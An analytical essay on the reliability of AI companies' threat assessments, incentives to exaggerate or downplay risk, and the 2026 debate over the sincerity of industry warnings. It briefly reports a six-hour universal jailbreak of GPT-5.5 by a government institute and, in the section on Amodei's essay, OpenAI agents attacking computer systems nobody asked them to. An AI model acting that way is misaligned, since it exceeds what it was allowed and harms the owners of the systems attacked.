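# Corporate influence over public discussion of AI risk, and the reliability of industry threat assessments

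## What is an industry threat assessment, and how could it mislead?

An AI threat assessment is a published judgement of what harm an AI system could cause or has caused, how likely the harm is and how severe. Governments and universities write some, but many come from frontier developers, the companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) whose AI models are among the most capable. These companies sell the models whose dangers they describe, and they hold the records of how customers use them. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the safety testing also happens inside the companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that everyone from policymakers to ordinary users tends to rely on the results developers disclose instead of running separate tests.

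Some critics of this arrangement think the companies play down dangers to keep selling, while others think they exaggerate dangers to look powerful or to invite rules that would burden smaller rivals. Judging either complaint takes some knowledge of what the documents are and how they can mislead.

### The documents

The most familiar industry threat assessment is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its own safety and capability tests. The developer's employees write it. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for each major launch until he resigned in protest at the industry's approach to safety. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints his resignation statement. The data come from automated test suites and from red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave. The company largely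 decides how much of this to publish. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found OpenAI's card for that model thin compared with the enormous ones Anthropic produces.

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can in principle repeat some of the tests, but the cards rarely give enough detail. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of about 102,000 published test results, includes 180 cases in which the developer and an outsider both reported a figure for the same model on the same test. The developers' entries filled in none of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the outsiders' entries filled in 16.6 per cent. Safeguards are harder to check than abilities, because a company can change them right up to launch. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examined GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's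 refusals across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

A risk report is broader, setting out what a company's models can do, what protections surround them and how much danger the company thinks remains. Anthropic issued its first under the current version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. (A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards.) Checking such a report depends on the company granting access, because the report rests partly on things customers don't see, such as the security around the model's files, and the public version may have passages blacked out. To review a single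 section for its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, saw five passages missing from the public text, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company itself judges the report significantly redacted.

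Misuse reports describe what criminals, spies and fraudsters have tried to do with a company's models. The company's investigators write them from account records and conversation logs. Outsiders cannot inspect those logs, though a victim, a police force or another company that encountered the same attacker may have some of the evidence. Incident reports cover the company's own failures, such as a data leak or a model acting beyond its instructions. They also rely on internal logs. An organisation harmed by the failure can sometimes publish its own account, which is often the best check available.

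Economic studies examine a slower kind of harm, mainly job loss. A developer's economists, sometimes with academic co-authors, sample conversations with the company's product and sort them by type of work. Outside economists can compare the conclusions with official employment figures, but they usually cannot re-sort the conversations themselves. One company's customers also do not represent the workforce as a whole.

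Policy staff and lawyers write the submissions to governments. Many companies commented, for example, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew up its framework for managing AI risk. Anyone can read and answer a published submission, but its evidence may be harder to check because it can come from any of the documents above. A weak figure from a test may appear in a system card, then in a submission, and so reach the people drafting a rule.

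### Who made the assessment, and who paid

All of these are first-party assessments, made by the company that built the system. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither built the system nor is controlled by its builder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff between the two. A company has access to everything, but its statements lack credibility because it has a conflict of interest. An outside assessor may be free of that conflict but lack the access needed to judge the risk. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report with authority on some subjects, such as where their training data came from or what their infrastructure costs.

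An outside assessor may also be paid by the company, which raises the problem of sponsorship bias, a systematic tendency of studies to favour the interests of whoever paid for them. Medical researchers have studied it longest. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of research on drugs and medical devices, counts a study as sponsored whether a company ran it or paid someone else to. By that standard, a developer's system card and a test it commissions from a contractor are both sponsored work. The review found results favourable to the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often in industry studies as in others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* notes that the usual checks on study design could not account for the difference.

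Once an industry assessment reaches government, it may contribute to regulatory capture, the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that a claim of capture needs three things: an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. It isn't enough to show that a company gains from a rule. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, add that capture can produce weak rules, or none, as well as strict rules that keep newcomers out of a market. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think that capture had already happened in the United States.

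Information capture is control over regulatory decisions gained through the volume or complexity of the information an industry supplies. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, developed the idea from American pollution rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything it is sent, so a party with money and technical staff can keep submitting material until its opponents are exhausted, without having to persuade them. Wagner argues that this can happen without any intent to manipulate, whereas capture as Carpenter and Moss define it requires intent. A developer could therefore contribute to information capture with an entirely honest document, if it is long enough.

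### Four ways to mislead

An assessment can mislead a reader in four ways. The result may be false, through error or fraud. The company may have made a biased choice of question, answering it correctly but leaving a more important one unexamined. It may have withheld a result that would have changed the reader's conclusion. Or it may have described a sound result in words that overstate or understate it.

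Medical Xpress (2017) reports a longer list of sponsors' methods from medical researchers (framing, design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting, spin), but they fall under the same four. Antidepressant trials show two of the four used together. Catalog of Bias describes a comparison of the trials drug companies carried out before approval with those published in journals. The US drug regulator judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged 36 negative or doubtful, of which 22 were never published, 11 were published with a favourable spin and 3 were reported accurately. The drugs' average effect looked roughly 30 per cent larger in the journals than in the regulator's files. The comparison was possible because of those files, and a doctor with only the journals could not have known what was missing.

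Evidence for misleading presentation on its own is weaker. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* cites five papers in which conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.84. The confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 1.01, so it narrowly includes 1, which would mean no difference.

### One finding, from test to hearing

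In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. It measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Sixty volunteers with no training in biology each spend an afternoon writing a laboratory plan for a harmless stand-in virus. Thirty may use the model, and the other thirty may use only a search engine. Specialists mark the plans and pass six from the search-engine group and twelve from the model group.

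A company's choice of what to test limits what its threat assessment can show. For example, a test in which novices work on a written task for an afternoon does not show what they could do in a month of laboratory work, or how much the model would help a trained biologist. A team that spends its budget testing for virus risks also has less left to test for fraud. These choices may be innocent, since every test has to leave something out, but each affects what the company can later claim to have found.

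The result could also be wrong. If the specialists know which plans came from the model group, they may let their expectations affect their marks. If the engineers test an early version of the model, or give it poor instructions, twelve passes may understate what a determined user would get from the finished product.

The company then drafts its system card. By now it has repeated the trial with biology graduates and found a wider gap: 8 of 30 pass with the search engine and 19 of 30 with the model. A manager argues that publishing this result would show terrorists whom to recruit, so the company cuts the second trial from the draft. The argument may be sincere, but the omission misleads readers either way. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details about chemical and biological threats to avoid helping attackers, and that outsiders can rarely tell from public information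 whether a company has softened or withheld a bad finding.

For the amateurs, the company reports "no statistically significant uplift". This is true, but the groups were small. The pass rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 3 to plus 43 percentage points. The trial therefore cannot rule out either that the model made no difference or that it tripled the pass rate, and the data do not support reading "not significant" as "not dangerous". (For the graduates the interval runs from about 13 to 60 points, which excludes zero.) The wording may also affect the company's own decisions. Its safety framework will probably contain a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards. If the threshold is worded as "significant uplift", the company can treat this result as permission to launch.

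A journalist reads the same card, divides twelve by six and writes that AI doubles an amateur's ability to build a virus. The headline leaves out the words "plan" and "harmless" and the size of the groups. People are now alarmed by the same numbers that the card had used to reassure them. The company may correct the story, or may let it stand because it suits the company's interests.

At the legislative hearing, a senator quotes the doubling. The company's witness answers, accurately, that the difference was not significant. Nobody asks about the graduates, because only the company's side knows they exist. The committee spends its two hours on viruses, the subject the company happened to test, and its staff then draft a bill that defines a dangerous model as one that gives significant uplift to amateurs. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described real cases of both problems,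 in which companies steered officials towards particular issues and supplied the measures officials use to judge harm. When an agency later has to write the detailed rules, the company files nine hundred pages of trial protocols, and the one small charity that might have objected lacks the resources to read them. This adds information capture to the other faults, even though every statement in the file may be true.

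### What an interest proves

The invented company's figures are not necessarily wrong just because the company stood to gain from them. Whether twelve people passed depends on how those people performed. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about accusations of capture. If a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father's murder, investigators should look at him, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

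Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, argues that medicine should drop the idea of a funding bias. Cochrane's reviewers define bias as a systematic error in results. To establish one, researchers must identify the mechanism that produces the error and show by experiment or observation that it does. He thinks nobody has done this for industry money as such. Sponsored trials did no worse than others on the standard checks, and did better on blinding, the practice of hiding who received which treatment. He wants readers to examine the influence of private funding case by case instead of treating it as an original sin. The sociologist Sergio Sismondo, whose work he discusses, replies in effect that the influence comes from many small decisions, each acceptable under the rules, so the checks miss it.

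Roig-Loscertales has the stronger argument about any single study. An average tendency across hundreds of drug trials cannot show that one system card is wrong, or by how much. His argument is weaker for a whole body of evidence, because when a trial goes unpublished, there is no error for anyone to find.

An interest does change how much a listener can learn from a statement. If a company would have announced that its model was safe whether or not it was, the announcement provides no information about the model's safety, even when it is true. The listener needs some reason beyond the company's assurance to think that it would also have published a bad result. Reading the document more closely cannot supply that reason, because only one of the four faults, a false result, puts a wrong number on the page. In the invented case, every printed figure could be correct and the senator would still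 have been misinformed. To find the other three faults, a checker needs the list of trials the company ran, the plan it wrote before running them and the raw scores, all of which the company holds.

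## What does a company gain or lose by the way it describes AI risk?

What a company stands to gain largely determines whether its description of a danger would change if the facts changed. AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to play it down, and one company can have both in the same week if it meets with investors and then with a legislator.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

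When a company warns that its AI model is dangerous, it also implies that the model is capable. A model that could help somebody break into a bank could presumably also help the bank find its own weak points. Investors and customers who hear the warning may therefore value the company's technology more highly, without the company having to promote it.

Warnings can also lead to rules, which large companies can often afford better than small ones. And a company may prefer to talk about distant harms, such as a future system that escapes human control, because nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. While officials discuss it, they have less time for fraud, copyright or job losses. (This could backfire, since officials who become frightened of AI in general may look harder at its present harms too.)

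The reasons for a company to play down danger are more familiar. After an accident, its earlier warning about a model can become evidence that it knew of the danger and sold the model anyway. A hospital is unlikely to buy from a supplier that describes its own product as unreliable. A government convinced of the danger might ban the company's next model when the company had only hoped for a testing rule.

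Liability can also give a company a reason to disclose risks, because a seller that fails to warn customers of a known hazard can lose in court. Lawyers tend to respond by listing everything that could go wrong. This protects the company, but readers can't tell from the list which risks to worry about.

A company can also exaggerate and understate risk in the same document. It may benefit most if people believe that its model would be very dangerous in the wrong hands but is quite safe in the company's own. To encourage that belief, it would overstate what the model can do and understate the chance that its safeguards fail.

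What a company gains or loses depends on its business. A closed-model developer sells access to a model it keeps on its own servers. It can watch for misuse and cut off customers, so a general fear of powerful models favours it over competitors who give theirs away. But any harm would come through its own service, and evidence that its safeguards fail would hurt it badly. It would therefore probably be more open about what models can do than about how well its safeguards work.

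An open-model developer publishes its models' files for anyone to download, alter and run. It cannot recall them or see how people use them. The obvious remedy for a dangerous open model is not to publish it, so admitting serious danger threatens the company's whole way of working. The company therefore has more reason to play down misuse and to stress a different danger, that a few closed companies will control the technology.

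Chip makers sell hardware to large and small AI developers. They gain when customers expect AI to become powerful, and they lose if frightened governments limit how much computing power people can use or where chips can go. A rule that bankrupts small AI developers does little to help chip makers and may leave them with fewer customers. Chip makers therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate AI's power but little reason to exaggerate its danger. All of this is inferred from how the companies earn their money, and some companies are in two or three of these businesses.

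### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) model an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. A new product standard raises everyone's costs, the small firms produce less, and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

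If the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rise is

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η)]

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), ε is how strongly customers' demand responds to price, η is how strongly the small firms' supply responds to it, and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. A standard that adds $9 a unit to the small firms' costs then raises the price by $4. The dominant firm profits as long as the standard adds less than $4 to its own average cost.

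Salop and Scheffman compare raising rivals' costs with a price war, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs requires no initial loss and is profitable even if the rivals survive. They point out that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Safety testing of AI models does not fit the formula exactly, because most of its cost is fixed. A developer pays for the tests once per model, however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs reduce competition mainly by pushing small firms out of the market or deterring them from entering, an effect Salop and Scheffman also mention. A $20 million testing programme would cost 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, and half for one earning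 $40 million. Exempting small developers would remove most of the larger company's advantage.

Large firms may benefit from new rules even when nobody has exaggerated anything. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for new technologies tend to entrench established companies, because those companies have enough at stake to organise and each member of the public does not. He would rather leave AI mostly to the general law of fraud and injury. But a rule that is profitable for a large firm may still be good for the public. Salop and Scheffman allow that consumers may be better off overall if the measure makes the product worth more to them, as a good safety rule might.

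Rules of this kind often have two groups of supporters. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle describes reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist and finding, to his surprise, that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the costly ones. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal drink when the bars are shut. Politicians can give the moral case as their reason in public, and the commercial supporters bring money and organisation.

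In AI, researchers who fear the technology could be the Baptists and a large developer the bootlegger. Believers in open research and companies that would save on compliance can form a similar alliance against regulation. A later working paper, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), also applies the theory to deregulation. Yandle adds that bootleggers take a risk, because technology may change and leave a company held back by the rules that once protected it. Finding a bootlegger in the coalition does not show that the Baptists are wrong, since alcohol did harm people.

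### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, nobody can verify it, and it doesn't commit the speaker to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. In its model, the speaker knows a number that the listener doesn't, and the listener hears the speaker's message before taking an action that affects them both.

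Suppose a model's danger is measured from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the rules to be as strict as the model is dangerous, the company wants them 10 points laxer, and each cares only about how far the rules end up from its own ideal. If the regulator believed whatever the company reported, a company whose model was at 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the company would then report 20 points too low, and as each kept adjusting to the other, the reports would soon become meaningless.

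Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the company can say only "low" or "high", and says "low" for any risk below 70 out of 100. The regulator sets rules at the middle of each range, so "low" brings rules at 35 and "high" brings rules at 85. A company whose model is at 60 would like rules at 50, and "low" gets it closer to that than "high" does. At 75 it would like rules at 65, and "high" gets it closer, so in both cases it has no reason to lie.

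Sobel and Crawford showed that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in such an exchange always reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The closer the two parties' interests are, the narrower the ranges can be. In the example, a gap of 5 points allows three ranges, and a gap of 25 or more makes talk useless. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants the danger to look larger than it is. So a developer that says its models "may pose serious risks", and won't be more precise, may be giving as much information as a sensible listener could believe.

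AI companies usually have more than one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed that this can make a speaker more honest. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it can afford its debts and its union to think it can't afford higher wages. Neither audience should believe what the firm tells it in private, but any public lie that pleases one audience hurts the firm with the other.

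Suppose that convincing investors its model is powerful brings an AI company $5 billion if the model really is powerful, but only $2 billion if it is weak, because investors eventually find out. Convincing regulators that the model is harmless saves the company $3 billion in either case. In private, the company would tell every investor that the model was powerful and every regulator that it was harmless. In public, it has to tell both groups the same thing. If the model is powerful, saying so brings in $5 billion and costs $3 billion. If the model is weak, admitting it saves $3 billion and forgoes $2 billion. The company therefore makes more money by being honest in both cases. But if falsely claiming power were worth $4 billion, the company would claim it whether or not it was true, and investors and regulators would learn nothing from the claim.

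This discipline works only if listeners think that more powerful models are more dangerous. A company can escape it by persuading people that its model is both powerful and fully under control, or by briefing officials in private.

### When silence gives bad news away

Test results differ from cheap talk because someone may be able to check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of verifiable disclosure to two 1981 papers that model a speaker who can withhold information but cannot lie.

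*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold anything up to 100 apples. A seller with a full box will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to zero. Buyers who hear nothing should therefore assume the box is empty. They can work this out without any experience of the seller, as long as they know he could have told them the number.

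By the same logic, readers should assume the worst about a developer that publishes nothing on whether its model helps people make viruses. If all readers assumed this, developers would voluntarily publish all but the worst results, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing if lying were already illegal. This argument depends on conditions that AI testing often fails to meet.

Buyers must be able to check a claim easily afterwards. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's boast, while "Twelve of thirty volunteers passed" is more like the diamond's weight.

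Listeners must also know that the company has something to withhold. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) says his model describes regulated firms and regulators as well as salesmen and customers. He notes that full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Otherwise, silence might only mean that the company never ran the test. The senator in the invented hearing could not assume the worst about the graduates' trial because he did not know it had taken place.

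Silence is also weaker evidence of bad results when developers have a respectable reason for it. If developers with reassuring results also withhold details to avoid helping terrorists, listeners can't tell from silence alone whose results are bad. Listeners also have to know which result a company would rather hide. A developer worried about regulators might hide a model's skill at biology, while one trying to impress investors might hide its lack of skill.

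Disclosure can also fail when there is too much information. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, and finds that the seller can then do best by reporting the most favourable items. If a mediocre model's safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best five of eight scores will have an expected mean of about 67, and the best five of forty will have an expected mean of about 93. Readers can allow for this if they know how many tests the company ran, but not if they see only the five scores.

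### How far a warning should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a company's warning should change a reader's estimate of danger. Suppose 20 of 100 new models pose a serious danger, so the reader's initial estimate for any one of them is 20 per cent. If the company warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 60 per cent of the safe ones, it issues 18 warnings about dangerous models and 48 about safe ones. A warning should therefore raise the reader's estimate only to 18 out of 66, or about 27 per cent.

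A second company also warns about 18 of the 20 dangerous models, but about only 8 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 26 models it warns about, 18 are dangerous, or 69 per cent. Both companies warn about dangerous models equally often, so the second company's warnings are more informative only because it usually doesn't warn about safe ones.

Reassurance works the same way. If a company has 100 models and 20 are dangerous, the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 20 per cent. If the company reassures the public about 90 per cent of the safe models and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, it will give 84 reassurances, 12 of them about dangerous models. A reassurance therefore lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent.

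| Company's habit | Says it if the model is dangerous | Says it if the model is safe | Estimate after the statement | Estimate if the statement never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns freely | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Warns selectively | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Reassures freely | 60% | 90% | 14% | 50% |

A statement's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, the chance of hearing it if the model is dangerous divided by the chance of hearing it if the model is safe. The ratio is 1.5 for the first company's warnings and 9 for the second's. A statement with a ratio of 1 is what Milgrom calls neutral news, and the reader should ignore it.

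The usefulness of a company's warnings doesn't show whether the company is honest. A company that warns about most models that are safe may be sincerely cautious, but its warnings won't help anyone tell safe models from dangerous ones.

### Statements against interest, and acts that cost something

The last column of the table shows how much a reader can learn when a company departs from its usual message. If the company that usually reassures does not, the estimate rises from 20 to 50 per cent. This is why a statement against a company's interest can carry more weight than a convenient one, because a company will rarely make a false claim that hurts it.

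It can be hard to tell whether a company's description of AI risk serves its interests. Warning that its model is dangerously capable may invite regulation, but it may also attract investors by suggesting that the model is powerful. An admission that the company's own safeguards failed is easier to interpret, since it is likely to please neither regulators nor investors.

An action can be more informative than a statement if a company with something to hide would lose by taking it. Grossman credits the economist Michael Spence with a model in which firms with better products signal their quality by offering larger warranties. Suppose a developer promises to pay $1 billion if its model causes a certain kind of disaster. The promise costs $10 million on average if the chance of that disaster is 1 per cent, and $200 million if it is 20 per cent. If the promise would win $100 million of extra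 business, only the developer with the safer model gains by making it. Customers can then learn something about the model without understanding any of the tests. In Grossman's own model, however, every seller offers a full warranty, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality. The warranty then protects buyers without revealing which sellers are good.

Grossman assumes that everyone can see afterwards whether the bad event happened and that the customer cannot affect its likelihood. Both assumptions may fail for AI, because investigators may be unable to trace the harm to one model and customers may cause it themselves. The company must also be able to pay, because a promise to cover losses larger than its total assets costs a reckless company little more than a careful one.

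A company can buy the same advertising campaign whether its model is safe or dangerous, so the expense alone is not evidence of danger. Delaying a launch is better evidence, though imperfect. If a company would postpone a launch in half of dangerous cases and 5 per cent of safe ones, a postponement should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 to 71 per cent. But companies also postpone launches because the product is unfinished or they are short of computers. If that happens in 30 per cent of safe cases, the same postponement should raise the estimate only to 29 per cent.

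Documents can fall between cheap talk and acts that require a sacrifice. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, observes that people communicate through several channels and that misreporting carries a penalty in only some of them. An executive risks little by exaggerating in an interview, but a false statement in a filing to investors can bring a fraud case. So when the two differ, the filing usually deserves more weight.

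### Which incentive wins

The theory is not enough to determine which incentive dominates in a given company. A developer that supports a testing law may fear the technology, want to burden its rivals or hope to prevent stricter regulation, and its public statement could read much the same in each case. Telling these motives apart would require knowing where the developer's revenue comes from, how soon it must raise money, and whether its lawyers or its researchers win internal arguments.

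The models also leave out motives that may matter a great deal. Grossman's seller never deals with the buyer again, and Farrell and Gibbons set reputation aside. An AI company that expects to publish many more system cards could lose a lot if it were caught misleading outsiders in one. Its staff may also believe what they write. Executives' statements and actions against their own interests are better evidence of that than any model of incentives.

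The percentages in the Bayesian example are just as hard to obtain. To learn that a company issues warnings for 60 per cent of safe models, somebody has to collect its past warnings and find out which were justified. This is feasible when the company claims that a model can find flaws in software, because outsiders with access can test the claim. Warnings of catastrophe cannot yet be checked this way. No catastrophe has followed them so far, but that could be because the technology is safe, because precautions worked, or because everyone was lucky.

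## Are AI companies' warnings sincere?

Nobody can yet check warnings of catastrophe against events, so people who distrust the AI companies tend to argue about motive. That argument grew heated in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of online posts that accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within another day. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former US congressman Adam Kinzinger declined to call this staged but thought the sequence very convenient.

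Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international agreement. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI. The AI Daily Brief lists objections, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop on its own.

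### What the critics allege

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies valued this highly need to sell something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the danger may be real but thinks the warnings help sell the product whether or not anyone intends them to. The investor Michael Burry calls them "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*.

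Serazio's argument gained a little support on 30 November, when Amodei published a sequel to his essay. While describing security measures, he mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that its model Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during that day's trading. Some investors had apparently read an essay on safety as news about what the product could do. But the passage they reacted to described Claude's usefulness, so the episode doesn't show that talk of extinction sells software.

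Others think the companies are changing the subject. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead defend themselves by talking about enormous future harms while politicians are trying to regulate discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction, and he says she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act some months later.

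His account establishes the order of events, but not that the warnings caused the weakening. Whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms is a question for experiments. The broad charge also fits Amodei poorly, since he has warned about cyberattacks and said in 2025 that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. She told the Associated Press (in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times) that armies already use AI systems to kill people and that the existential debate draws attention away from this.

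Another charge is that warnings keep rivals out. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told a reporter that the large developers were building a moat and giving safety as the reason. In his account, this could happen without a new law. If investors and chip suppliers come to regard two or three companies as the safest bets, smaller ones will struggle to get money and computing power.

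The legal version can be compared with what Amodei proposed in November. His rules would cover frontier developers and exempt smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block training runs and launches, including Anthropic's. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, and individual states could be stricter. A company trying to burden start-ups with regulation would presumably have proposed different rules. The plan would be harder on a company that has nearly caught up. Mynavi News describes the rules as covering developers at or near the frontier, so a challenger would become subject to them at about the time it became a competitive threat.

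Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a suspicion that AI companies call for pacing because they want to slow the huge capital outlays of a race nobody can win. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi estimates that Anthropic has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing. Critics have also explained the same warnings as a way to raise money for the race. Either motive could be real at a particular company, but suggesting one doesn't explain much when critics can supply a motive for any behaviour.

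### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the critics on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that this debate, unlike many about AI, isn't hard to resolve, because all the cynical stories are clearly false.

Alexander argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much as those inside. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation, but he gives percentages only for the whole group. He would need separate figures for academics and company staff to show that outsiders are as worried as insiders. If his description of the respondents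 is correct, the survey does show that concern is common in a group most of whose members have no AI product to sell.

Some of Alexander's examples are stronger than others. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both became campaigners in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also reports that Hinton worked at Google until he resigned that year. (Yann LeCun, who shared the award, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.) The people who resigned are better evidence, because someone who gives up shares to issue a warning isn't trying to raise their price. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

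However, outsiders may be less independent of the companies than their employment suggests. A critic of the AI safety movement complains in the essay *What just happened?* that its members hardly criticised the companies until recently. Many people in the movement and in the companies learned to think about AI risk from the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between people who had formed their views independently.

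Alexander's historical argument is much stronger. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could cooperate on safety. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, before he had any AI business. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At least in these three cases, then, the companies cannot have invented the fear as a marketing device.

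Altman's early statement is slightly more suspect than Amodei's, because he started OpenAI only ten months later. He also wrote in 2015 that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". A founder who believes this will probably count his own company among the good guys, and can sincerely want rules that favour it.

Alexander also argues that the alleged plots would be incredibly dumb. This argument has some merit, because a company that cared only about sales might have chosen a message that annoyed fewer people. Kinzinger, a critic of the industry, traces much of the public anger at data centres to two years of frightening talk from industry executives. President Trump has called the talk of risk to humanity a "hoax" that helps China.

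Anthropic's warnings about AI did not seem to deter investors. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17.1 per cent above the offer price. This weakens the claim that frightening people is obviously bad for business, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, and that would have attracted buyers even without the warnings.

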